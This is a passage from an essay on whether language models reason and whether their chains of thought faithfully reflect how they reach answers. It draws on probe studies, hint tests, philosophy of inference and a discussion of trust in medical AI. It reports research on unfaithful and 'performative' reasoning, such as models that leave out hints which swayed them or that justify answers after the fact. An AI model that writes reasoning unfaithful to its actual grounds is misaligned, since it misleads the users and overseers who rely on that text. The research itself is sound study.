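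Their main evidence comes from experiments with mazes. A standard search algorithm called A* finds a path through a maze and can keep a record of every square it considers. The group trained transformers on mazes with these records and the resulting paths, so each model learned to write a record and then a path. Since A* follows exact rules, software can check whether a record is valid. The models sometimes wrote an invalid record and then a correct path, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

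The group then trained other models on records that belonged to different mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned this way. On one kind of maze, a model trained on correct records found the right path 100 per cent of the time, and a model trained on swapped records did so 98 per cent of the time, although none of its records were valid. On another kind, the scores were 99 and 77 per cent. Correct records gave the better score on all five kinds of maze, so their content seems to have helped somewhat. In other experiments by the group, swapped records worked as well as correct ones or better, and accuracy fell only when the training mixed the two. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that a model needs a consistent pattern to learn, whether or not the pattern means anything.

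In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati hypothesizes that the text helps a model retrieve something close to the right answer from what it learned in training. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where almost any related words will do. The finding that some models benefit from filler tokens is consistent with this hypothesis, though filler could also help by letting the network do more computation.

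The maze experiments show that a model can learn to benefit from text that makes no sense, but they don't show that chatbots' reasoning text makes no sense, because nobody trained the chatbots on swapped steps. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people can often interpret the text as reasoning, but say that this may be accidental and that users shouldn't base their trust on it. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check the answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, than if they saw only the answer.

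Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, and told Quanta that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed some earlier critical results from Apple researchers as products of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Everyone the magazine interviewed agreed that failures found in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

### When the answer is settled before the text reaches it

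Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model arrives at its answer. Most of the team work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. They took two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from different points in its chain of thought. They did so in three ways:

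- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- A second language model read the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model has kept writing as if it were undecided. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* calls this performative reasoning, but says that "performative" does not imply deception.

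One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3, which requires brackets after "print". DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning favoured the Python 2 answer until its 38th step, which pointed out the difference between the versions. The probe's prediction switched at about the same point.

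The history question was typical of MMLU, an exam that mostly tests recall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started close to chance and improved along with the reader. Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the two gained accuracy as the text went on. A difference near 0 means they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU (easier) | GPQA (harder) |
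|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The two exams differ in more than difficulty, but the team also gave the MMLU questions to smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the questions are harder for them. For these models, the answer was less predictable at the start, and the gap between probe and reader was smaller. So a large model can recall the answer to a question that a small model has to work out in writing.

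A probe can find information that the model does not use. Interrupting the model provides a check, because the model then gives the answer itself. On the easier questions, these answers also matched its final choice early on. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and 33 per cent on GPQA, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues say that when a model writes "aha", readers have no grounds for supposing that anything has changed inside it. Boppana and colleagues also counted the places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation on MMLU. These were about twice as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence was low at some point as in those where it was high throughout. Such remarks therefore carry some information about the network's state. But they did not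 reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a particular "aha" may not mark a change inside the model.

### Harder problems and the need for written steps

Defenders of written reasoning reply that the failures occur mostly when the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. A model that can answer a question in one forward pass can write anything beforehand without making its answer worse. When a problem takes too many steps for one pass, the model needs the text to store intermediate results. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or memory of earlier steps, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. The hint test is a poor guide to such tasks because a model can copy a hint without a scratchpad.

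The contrast above between MMLU and GPQA fits this reply, and so do the older deletion tests by Lanham and colleagues, which Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) summarises. Deleting the whole chain of thought had little effect on accuracy on easy benchmarks, but on hard ones, deleting text or inserting a mistake lowered accuracy a lot, and mistakes near the beginning lowered it most.

However, a model can depend on its text even if the text is not a good account of its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its written steps from whether a wrong step constrains what it writes next. The model that wrote 16 and then used 13 may well have needed its text for the rest of the problem, but that mistake did not constrain it.

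*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also found that harder problems do not always make chains of thought more faithful. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, 18 per cent of chains of thought were unfaithful on easy problems and 38 per cent on hard ones. It suggests that models justify easy answers after the fact, but skip steps or contradict themselves on very hard problems. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that ought to support an answer, judging by their meaning, with the steps that actually influence it. The more an answer depended on steps that should not have mattered, the less certain the model tended to be, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. If models are less certain on hard problems, their answers to those problems may depend on the written steps in ways that a reader would not guess.

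Arcuschin and colleagues saw skipped steps in problems from the Putnam, a hard university maths contest. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ there are positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n = 1$. It then tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and said that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any larger $n$. The answer, $n = 1$, is right, but Claude had checked nothing after that one failed attempt. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. The researchers take this as a sign that Claude did not use the step to reach its answer. But Claude may also have overlooked the flaw while writing and spotted it when asked to check, as people do. Reasoning models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points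 less often than ordinary models.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for confirming one. In the Putnam solution, for example, a reader who spots the jump knows that the argument fails. But if Claude had written a better-looking argument, the reader could not have told whether Claude had used it to reach its answer.

Outsiders cannot measure much of this in the newest commercial models because the raw chain of thought is hidden. Independent researchers cannot delete a step from it or compare it with the network's activations. Users see at most a summary, which may differ from the raw text even when the raw text is faithful.

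## Whether emulated reasoning is reasoning

Even if researchers could read every word a model wrote and every number it computed, they could still disagree about whether it had reasoned, because they might define reasoning differently. Two common comparisons in this dispute support opposite conclusions.

### Storms and sums

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. He said that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet, and that there is no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand. The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. For example, a program that simulates a clerk adding 36 and 59 produces the actual sum, 95.

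A storm consists of wind and water, so a process that predicts a storm without containing any water is not itself a storm. Addition, however, is a relation between numbers, and brass wheels, neurons and silicon can all carry it out. Searle disagreed in later work, holding that a calculator adds only in the sense that people interpret its states as numbers. A shopkeeper can charge the customer the same total whether or not Searle is right.

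Simulated reasoning, like simulated addition, produces a result people can use. If a program that simulates a detective concludes that the knife is in the garden, the police can dig there. But the result can't be all that matters, because someone who guesses that 36 + 59 is 95 has not added. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 by combining a rough total with a last digit. Schools don't teach that method, but most people would probably still call it adding. So addition can be done in many ways, though guessing isn't one of them. Much of the dispute over reasoning is about how much the method matters.

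### A machine with every reply stored

On one view, a system that gives the right outputs is reasoning, however it produces them. Ned Block designed his imaginary machine, Blockhead, as a counterexample. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line from it. It could answer the ice-cube question, and give good reasons if asked, but it only matches strings. Block concluded that the machine shows only its programmers' intelligence. If he is right, a reasoner and a non-reasoner can give identical outputs, so reasoning must involve more than outputs.

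Nobody could build Blockhead. Suppose that a person has 100 sensible things to say at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to each. To cover 40 turns, it needs 100<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, replies, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This makes outputs good evidence of reasoning, because if no real machine could hold a long, unpredictable conversation by looking up replies, one that holds such a conversation must be doing something else. Blockhead still counts against the view that reasoning consists in giving the right outputs, since a definition should also cover machines that are merely possible.

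In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro applies this reasoning to language models. The open model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text was 30 to 100 times larger. It can't have stored all that text, so it must have extracted patterns from it. Gilestro cautions that a model can still memorise particular passages and test questions, and that compression does not amount to understanding, since ordinary file-compression software also exploits patterns.

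A lookup table is easy to build for a narrow range of questions, such as the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which need only 10,000 entries. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of reasoning when the questions are few or predictable, and much stronger evidence when they are varied and new.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in *What is Inference?* (2014) for a stricter requirement, that a thinker who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. This "taking condition" separates inference from association. Someone who hears "Dallas" and "capital" and thinks "Austin" out of habit has not inferred anything. Blockhead fails the condition too, because it has no process for assessing whether one sentence supports another.

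It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief, that these premises support this conclusion, then it looks like one more premise. Lewis Carroll had shown the trouble with that in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

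The tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C, has Achilles write it down, and still asks why he should accept Z. Achilles now needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. To reach Z, a reasoner must at some point follow a rule without adding it to the premises. Boghossian tried to explain taking as following a rule, but allowed that rule-following might have no further explanation.

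Carroll's regress shows that nobody can state every rule they reason with, so it is unreasonable to require this of a chatbot. A physicist who lists the gas law and all the measurements has not listed the rule for putting numbers into a formula. If she added that rule, she would need another for applying it. A model that leaves some rules unstated may therefore still be reasoning. But the regress does not justify GPT-4's omission of the nail in the ice-cube question, because the nail is a fact about the case and can be stated in one sentence.

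Whether a model could meet the taking condition depends on how one reads the condition. If taking requires conscious appreciation, the question becomes whether models are conscious. On a more modest reading, a system must represent whether the steps support the conclusion, and that representation must affect what the system concludes.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a study in which reasoning models judged solutions with correct answers, some of which were reached by invalid reasoning. Using cases the model had judged correctly, the researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the reasoning was valid. They then tested the probe on cases where the model had accepted a bad argument for a correct answer. As the model worked through its evaluation, the probe's output shifted towards reflecting whether the answer was correct. The models therefore seem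 to represent something like whether the reasoning supports the answer, but a correct answer can override that representation. However, the models were judging finished solutions and may treat their own inferences differently.

In a similar mistake called belief bias, people accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Gilestro describes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere, he got up and walked. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink. Speech depends on the left hemisphere, which had not received the word. So even in people, a sincere statement of reasons does not prove taking.

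### Imitating someone who thinks aloud

Kempt and Lavie (2026) set a much weaker requirement in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model solves problems by imitating a person thinking aloud. It tries an approach, finds a mistake and carries on from its own text. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is itself a form of reasoning. They point out that children also learn to reason by copying others, and that adults often use rules of thumb without understanding the principles behind them.

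Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish computation from causal reasoning. In Felin and Holweg's view, people have theories about what can and cannot happen, whereas a model has only patterns in text. Kempt and Lavie agree that models lack common sense and contact with the world, and say that this makes their reasoning brittle. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a model may confuse two problems that have similar wording but different causes. But Kempt and Lavie don't think brittleness disqualifies it as reasoning, since few people reason like Newton and the rest are still considered to reason.

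That reply is fair, but the view is less behavioural than it sounds. Blockhead could print the same monologue, including the false starts and corrections, without working anything out. According to Kempt and Lavie, a reasoning model differs because it learns from what it has written. That is a claim about process. It holds best on hard problems but isn't always true, since Zhao and colleagues found that models barely used many of the steps they wrote.

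The argument also gives little support for saying that a chatbot reasons when it answers the Dallas question with the single word "Austin", because it hasn't imitated thinking aloud. Kempt and Lavie consider whether written steps express a reasoning process already going on inside the model. They call this possible but see little reason yet to believe it. Someone who thinks that chatbots reason implicitly has to support this further claim with evidence from inside the model.

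### Following rules exactly

In *Position*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) judge whether a system reasons solely by its internal process. They call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning process. The name comes from the philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. Perfect reasoning zombies, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, are purely theoretical, but Lawrence and Maasch think imperfect ones already exist. They don't try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them.

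In their definition, a reasoner has beliefs $B$, evidence $E$ and a set of rules $R$, and updates its beliefs one step at a time:

$$B_{t+1} = r(B_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad r \in R_t$$

At step $t$, the reasoner picks a rule $r$ from its current set and applies it to its beliefs and the latest evidence to form a new belief. Lawrence and Maasch call the step valid if the new belief came from applying the rule, and they require the reasoner to apply the rule exactly, every time. Validity in this sense depends on the process that produced the belief, whereas a written argument can be valid regardless of who wrote it or how they found the answer.

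Reasoning can be valid even when it uses a false rule. A system that assumes every state's capital is the city with the state's leading public university will correctly answer "Austin" for Texas. In Lawrence and Maasch's terms, its reasoning is valid but not sound, because soundness also requires true premises, and the rule is one of them. They even allow a reasoner to choose its rules at random.

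Taken literally, the definition is too broad. "Find the matching conversation and type the next line" is a rule, and Blockhead follows it exactly. A transformer also applies fixed mathematical operations in every layer, so any such model would count as reasoning about vectors. Excluding these cases requires specifying which rules matter. Lawrence and Maasch leave this to the researcher, who must identify the rules, beliefs and evidence for each task. For the Dallas question, the relevant rule would link states to their capitals. The experiments that replaced Texas with California suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku applies something like this rule, but they don't show that it follows the rule exactly.

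The demand for exactness may also exclude people. Someone who forgets to carry the one in every fiftieth sum doesn't always apply the rule, but few would deny that they can reason about sums. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about natural intelligence, so their definition leaves open whether a model that makes mistakes as often as a person is a reasoner or a zombie.

### Explaining a wet lawn

Whether language models can perform abduction is disputed. Abduction is inference from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In a more demanding version, inference to the best explanation, the person compares rain with other possible causes, such as a sprinkler, and picks the one that explains the most. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that language models do either. They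 describe the models as stochastic at the core and abductive only in appearance, because the training text is full of explanations written by people and the models produce text with the same form.

Floridi and colleagues' main example is a riddle in which Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee, and the model has to explain what happened. A good model suggests that he slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and it rates slipping as more plausible. The researchers grant that this looks like forming and comparing hypotheses. But they say the model is copying how an investigator would talk, and that it rates slipping higher because stories about people slipping on spills are common. That explanation would be wrong if Bob had diabetes and fainted. They also say that models nearly always offer an explanation, even when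 a careful person would ask for more information.

Part of the argument resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since the computation behind a model's learned probabilities could include forming a hypothesis. In the preeclampsia case, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from symptoms to an unstated diagnosis and used it to choose its next question. Going from an effect to a hypothesised cause is abduction by Floridi and colleagues' own definition. The case does not show that the model compared preeclampsia with other diagnoses, so it is better evidence for this simpler kind of abduction than for inference to the best explanation.

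They also object that models don't check their hypotheses against the world. But their own account separates generating hypotheses from testing them, and places abduction in the first stage. A detective who forms a theory before looking for fingerprints has already made an abduction, so a lack of testing doesn't show that models can't make one.

Floridi and colleagues' claim about unfamiliar problems is easier to test. They think models that beat people at a reasoning task do so largely by using patterns learned from many similar examples, and they expect those models to fail if the problem changes. One could tell a model that the kitchen floor was dry under Bob's feet, or that he wore a medical bracelet, and see whether it changes its preferred explanation.

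Results in mathematics count against a strong form of the claim. Gilestro cites a project in which a Gemini-based agent worked on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems and found apparently new, correct solutions to five. The researchers warned that the model might have absorbed a solution indirectly from its training text. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. A proof of an open problem can't be a copy of a known solution, although it may combine known techniques. But these results come from deduction and search, and don't show how well models explain why Bob is on the floor.

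### Asking what difference it makes

Gilestro thinks many denials of machine intelligence are unfalsifiable. A critic starts out sure that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, then calls it mimicry when that thing does something that would normally count as intelligent. His human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Eighteen prominent men examined her and vouched that she had written it, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, not the moral situations.

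His challenge to sceptics is to name a test that would change their minds. The test must have a measurable outcome, a person who passed it would have to get the same credit, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, he argues, evidence has no bearing on the supposed missing ingredient. Let $E$ be the claim that a system has this ingredient, and let $D$ be everything anyone could observe about its behaviour and internal mechanism. If $D$ is equally likely with or without the ingredient, then $P(D \mid E) = P(D)$, and Bayes' theorem gives

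$$P(E \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(D)} = P(E)$$

Someone who began 10 per cent confident that the model really reasons would still be 10 per cent confident after seeing all the evidence. Gilestro concludes that "real" reasoning or understanding belongs in a theory only if it makes an independent difference to what we should expect to observe.

He mainly criticizes Floridi's earlier work, which holds that intelligence requires engaging with meaning and that language models process only form. If both premises are true by definition, no experiment can refute them. The same objection partly applies to the paper on abduction, which argues that a future model with a built-in "abduction engine" would only reinforce its point, since current models would have needed the addition. But the paper's prediction that models fail on altered problems is empirical and could turn out false.

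The view that process matters meets Gilestro's challenge because $D$ includes the mechanism. Anyone who opened Blockhead would find a lookup table. Lawrence and Maasch likewise say that reasoners can be distinguished from zombies in theory, and often in practice. The taking condition also meets the challenge on its modest reading, which a probe and an intervention could test. It fails only if taking is a private state that affects neither behaviour nor mechanism.

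Gilestro also answers the complaint that a right answer reached for the wrong reason shouldn't count. Experienced doctors and chess players often can't say how they recognise a diagnosis or a good move, and we usually infer people's competence from their success without first asking for their reasons, though maths teachers mark the working as well as the answer. A fair standard can still ask more of models and test them differently, because their strengths follow a different pattern from people's. People who pass the same exam tend to have similar abilities outside it, so an employer can infer a lot from a score about what else a person can do. Early chatbots that could write essays miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Gilestro attributes partly to their reading tokens instead of letters.

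### Reliable without reasoning

Whether a system reasons and whether its answers are reliable are separate questions. The Mistral model that Yu tested worked through arithmetic problems in unwritten steps, so there is a good case that it reasoned, but it was often wrong. A correct table of two-digit sums contains no mistakes, though it does not reason. Melanie Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine a more useful example, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures using statistical associations that nobody fully understands but that seem to work.

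This shows a problem with one of Lawrence and Maasch's arguments. They say that any field that requires correctness will require guarantees of validity, because reasoning cannot be sound unless it is valid. But an answer can be correct without sound reasoning, and a valid process can still give a wrong answer if the rule is false, as the rule about universities is. Lawrence and Maasch accept that zombies are good enough for some purposes. For other purposes, their better argument for caring about process is that tests cover a limited number of cases, and a system may encounter rare or hostile ones in use.

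Process also matters when people or programs use the steps themselves. Nwadike and colleagues mention teaching, debugging and software agents, where a wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right. For example, a student who learns a false rule from a solution with the right answer may get the next problem wrong.

For someone deciding whether to use a system, the word "reasoning" matters less than how the system will handle new cases. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". A table of two-digit sums and a program that carries out addition will both score 100 per cent on a test of two-digit sums, but only the program can add 136 and 259. A buyer who has seen only the scores can't tell them apart.

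## The argument that unstated reasoning does not warrant trust

A hospital that picks a chatbot by its test scores is in the same position as the buyer who can't tell a table of sums from a program that adds. The scores describe cases someone has already tried, and the hospital needs to know about cases nobody has. Spelled out, the case that Vervoort and colleagues make against trusting implicit reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

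1. High-stakes use requires grounds for expecting correct answers in new cases.
2. A system's past correct answers may rest on shortcuts that fail in new cases.
3. Only stated hypotheses let someone detect such a shortcut before it does harm.
4. So unstated reasoning does not warrant trust in high-stakes use.

### Process and track record

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system as believing that it will keep a certain contract and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever people rely on the system to do, such as giving correct doses or treating patients of every race alike. A system is trustworthy if it is able to keep the contract, and trust in it is warranted if its trustworthiness causes that trust.

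Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If the trust doesn't change, it rested on something other than the model's quality, such as a polished interface. Trust in a good model can be unwarranted too. A nurse who relies on an accurate dose calculator because she likes its design will come to no harm, but she would have relied just as much on a bad one that looked the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar point, that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

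Warranted trust can come from a system's process or from its track record. Jacovi and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic trust. In their example of intrinsic trust, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, but must know that they are respectable and support the advice. Intrinsic trust in an AI system requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning match the user's idea of good reasoning. Someone who knows no medicine could follow every branch of a small medical decision tree and still not know whether to trust it.

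A patient may also trust a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for many years, or who graduated from a medical school with rigorous exams. The patient is then trusting the evaluation. For this trust to be warranted, the evaluation has to use cases like those in which people will rely on the doctor or AI system, those cases must not change much over time, and the score has to measure what people care about.

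On this account, a track record can warrant trust in a system whose process nobody has seen, so the conclusion doesn't follow merely from the reasoning being unstated. The argument also has to show that track records are not enough to warrant trust in high-stakes use, which premise 2 is supposed to do.

### Grounds for expecting a correct answer

Few people would dispute premise 1, because nobody can take back a fatal dose after learning that the answer was wrong. It is harder to say what the grounds could be. The philosopher P. D. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that a single reliability figure is not enough, because a chatbot's error rate depends on the topic and the wording of the question, and its developers may change the model between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or someone may have patched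 only that answer.

Magnus thinks transparency doesn't solve the problem either, because even a user who knew every detail of the algorithm and its training could not work out how likely the next answer is to be true. Premise 3 concerns a different kind of transparency, which is about the hypotheses behind a particular answer.

The grounds for trust also don't have to come from the model. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software often guides them and verifies their output. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Premise 1 therefore places a demand on the model only where it is impractical to check its answers independently.

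### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a dangerous shortcut, which comes from a project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77.

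The project also tried a system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have put them in danger.

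The link between asthma and survival is a shortcut because it leaves out the intensive care that explains it. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the shortcut, because the test patients would have received the same care. A model that counted asthma as protective should therefore have predicted their outcomes better than one that didn't. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the evaluation was not trustworthy, because it used patients whom doctors had already treated, while the hospital wanted advice about patients whose treatment was still undecided.

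The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk, and they decided not to use the network on patients. They could have repaired this, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might advise sending them home. The project used a logistic regression model instead. That model had also learned the pattern, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

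Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is meant to do. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says a model with the same pattern is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

This case strongly supports premise 2 but is awkward for premise 3. The neural network never stated a hypothesis. The researchers became suspicious of it because a different system, trained on the same kind of data, had learned a readable rule. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that this second system learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s noticed that the data made both look protective. Researchers discovered this only after training a newer kind of readable model, which graphs the risk for each fact about the patient.

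Someone also has to recognise a bad hypothesis when they read it. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, so the rule immediately looked wrong to them. But in the newer model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The researchers could not tell whether these jumps reflect something real, such as retirement or doctors treating the very old differently, or are accidents of the data. The graph shows exactly what the model does, but not why the pattern exists.

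### Right answers from the wrong rule

The pneumonia models were not language models, but language models also take such shortcuts. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems even in fields where, unlike in mathematics, they can't verify the answers. She was talking about research, and her own example, AlphaFold, is an exception.

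Her own group has measured how often the reason is wrong. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. The researchers asked for both the rule and the finished grid, and judged whether the rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

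OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 76 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples only by accident. That share was also about 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colour numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. In the row 3, 5, 8, each number appears once, so the rule returns 5, which is also the middle number. If the row is changed to 5, 3, 8, the rule still returns 5, but the right answer is 3. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule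 fitted every example but gave the wrong result on the test grid, which is the kind of failure described in premise 2.

The comparison with people is rough because the people saw pictures, and might also have used number tricks if they had seen tables. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and they did not test any newer models. An unintended rule is not always worse than the intended one, since a pattern that no person would notice may hold in every future case.

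### Other ways to catch a shortcut

Beger and colleagues found these shortcuts by asking the models to state the rule, so stated hypotheses can reveal shortcuts that a score does not. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that only stated hypotheses can reveal them.

One alternative is to test each rule on more cases. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles with any number of test grids. They made 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A tester who used one grid per puzzle would have credited the models with many rules they could not apply consistently. The failures don't show whether a model had the wrong rule or made mistakes applying the right one, but a buyer may not need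 to know.

A similar test could have exposed the asthma problem. Someone could have given the neural network the same patient's record with and without asthma and seen whether the predicted risk fell. Each record in one of the data sets had only 46 entries, so changing each one in turn would have been easy.

Neither test carries over easily to a chatbot that advises on patients. Mondorf and colleagues could generate new grids because a program computes the right answer to each, but nobody can generate new patients with known outcomes. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary people's care just to get better data. There is also no list of 46 things to change in a conversation, so testers have to guess which details might mislead the model, and a stated hypothesis can alert them to one they had not thought of. This seems to me the best argument for premise 3, though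 it shows only that stated hypotheses are useful, not that they are indispensable.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues found that their models represent puzzles similarly when the puzzles call for the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, even if the rules are otherwise very different. That shows which puzzles a model treats as alike, but not which rule it applies to them. The experiments on Claude that replaced Texas with California come closer to showing how a model reasons, since they test one particular step. Both methods need access to the model's activations, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

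Premise 3 also assumes that stated hypotheses reveal shortcuts, and they may not. In a logistic regression, the weight for asthma is part of the calculation, so it necessarily reflects how the model makes its prediction. A chatbot's list of hypotheses is more generated text, which may leave out what influenced its answer. When hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, it mentioned them only a quarter of the time. If a chatbot had learned that asthma lowers risk, it could recommend sending an asthmatic patient home and cite her normal temperature and steady breathing without mentioning asthma.

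Unfaithful reasons can still help a doctor check a single answer. But premise 3 is about how the model will treat the next patient, so it requires hypotheses that are both stated and faithful.

### Experts who can't say how they know

People often trust experts who can't state their grounds. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and said that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced nurse may see that a baby is seriously ill before she can point to a symptom. If unstated reasoning never warranted trust, her colleagues would be wrong to trust her judgment.

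When people do give reasons, the reasons may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

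They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited the twirling instead, though it hadn't helped anyone.

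Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one. Other psychologists disputed how far this extends. Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and their subjects were shoppers and students, not experts at work. Even so, the studies make it hard to argue that machines should give faithful reasons because people do.

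Defenders of the distrust argument can reply that experts get feedback and are accountable. A nurse learns which babies turned out to be ill, and she has to answer for her mistakes.

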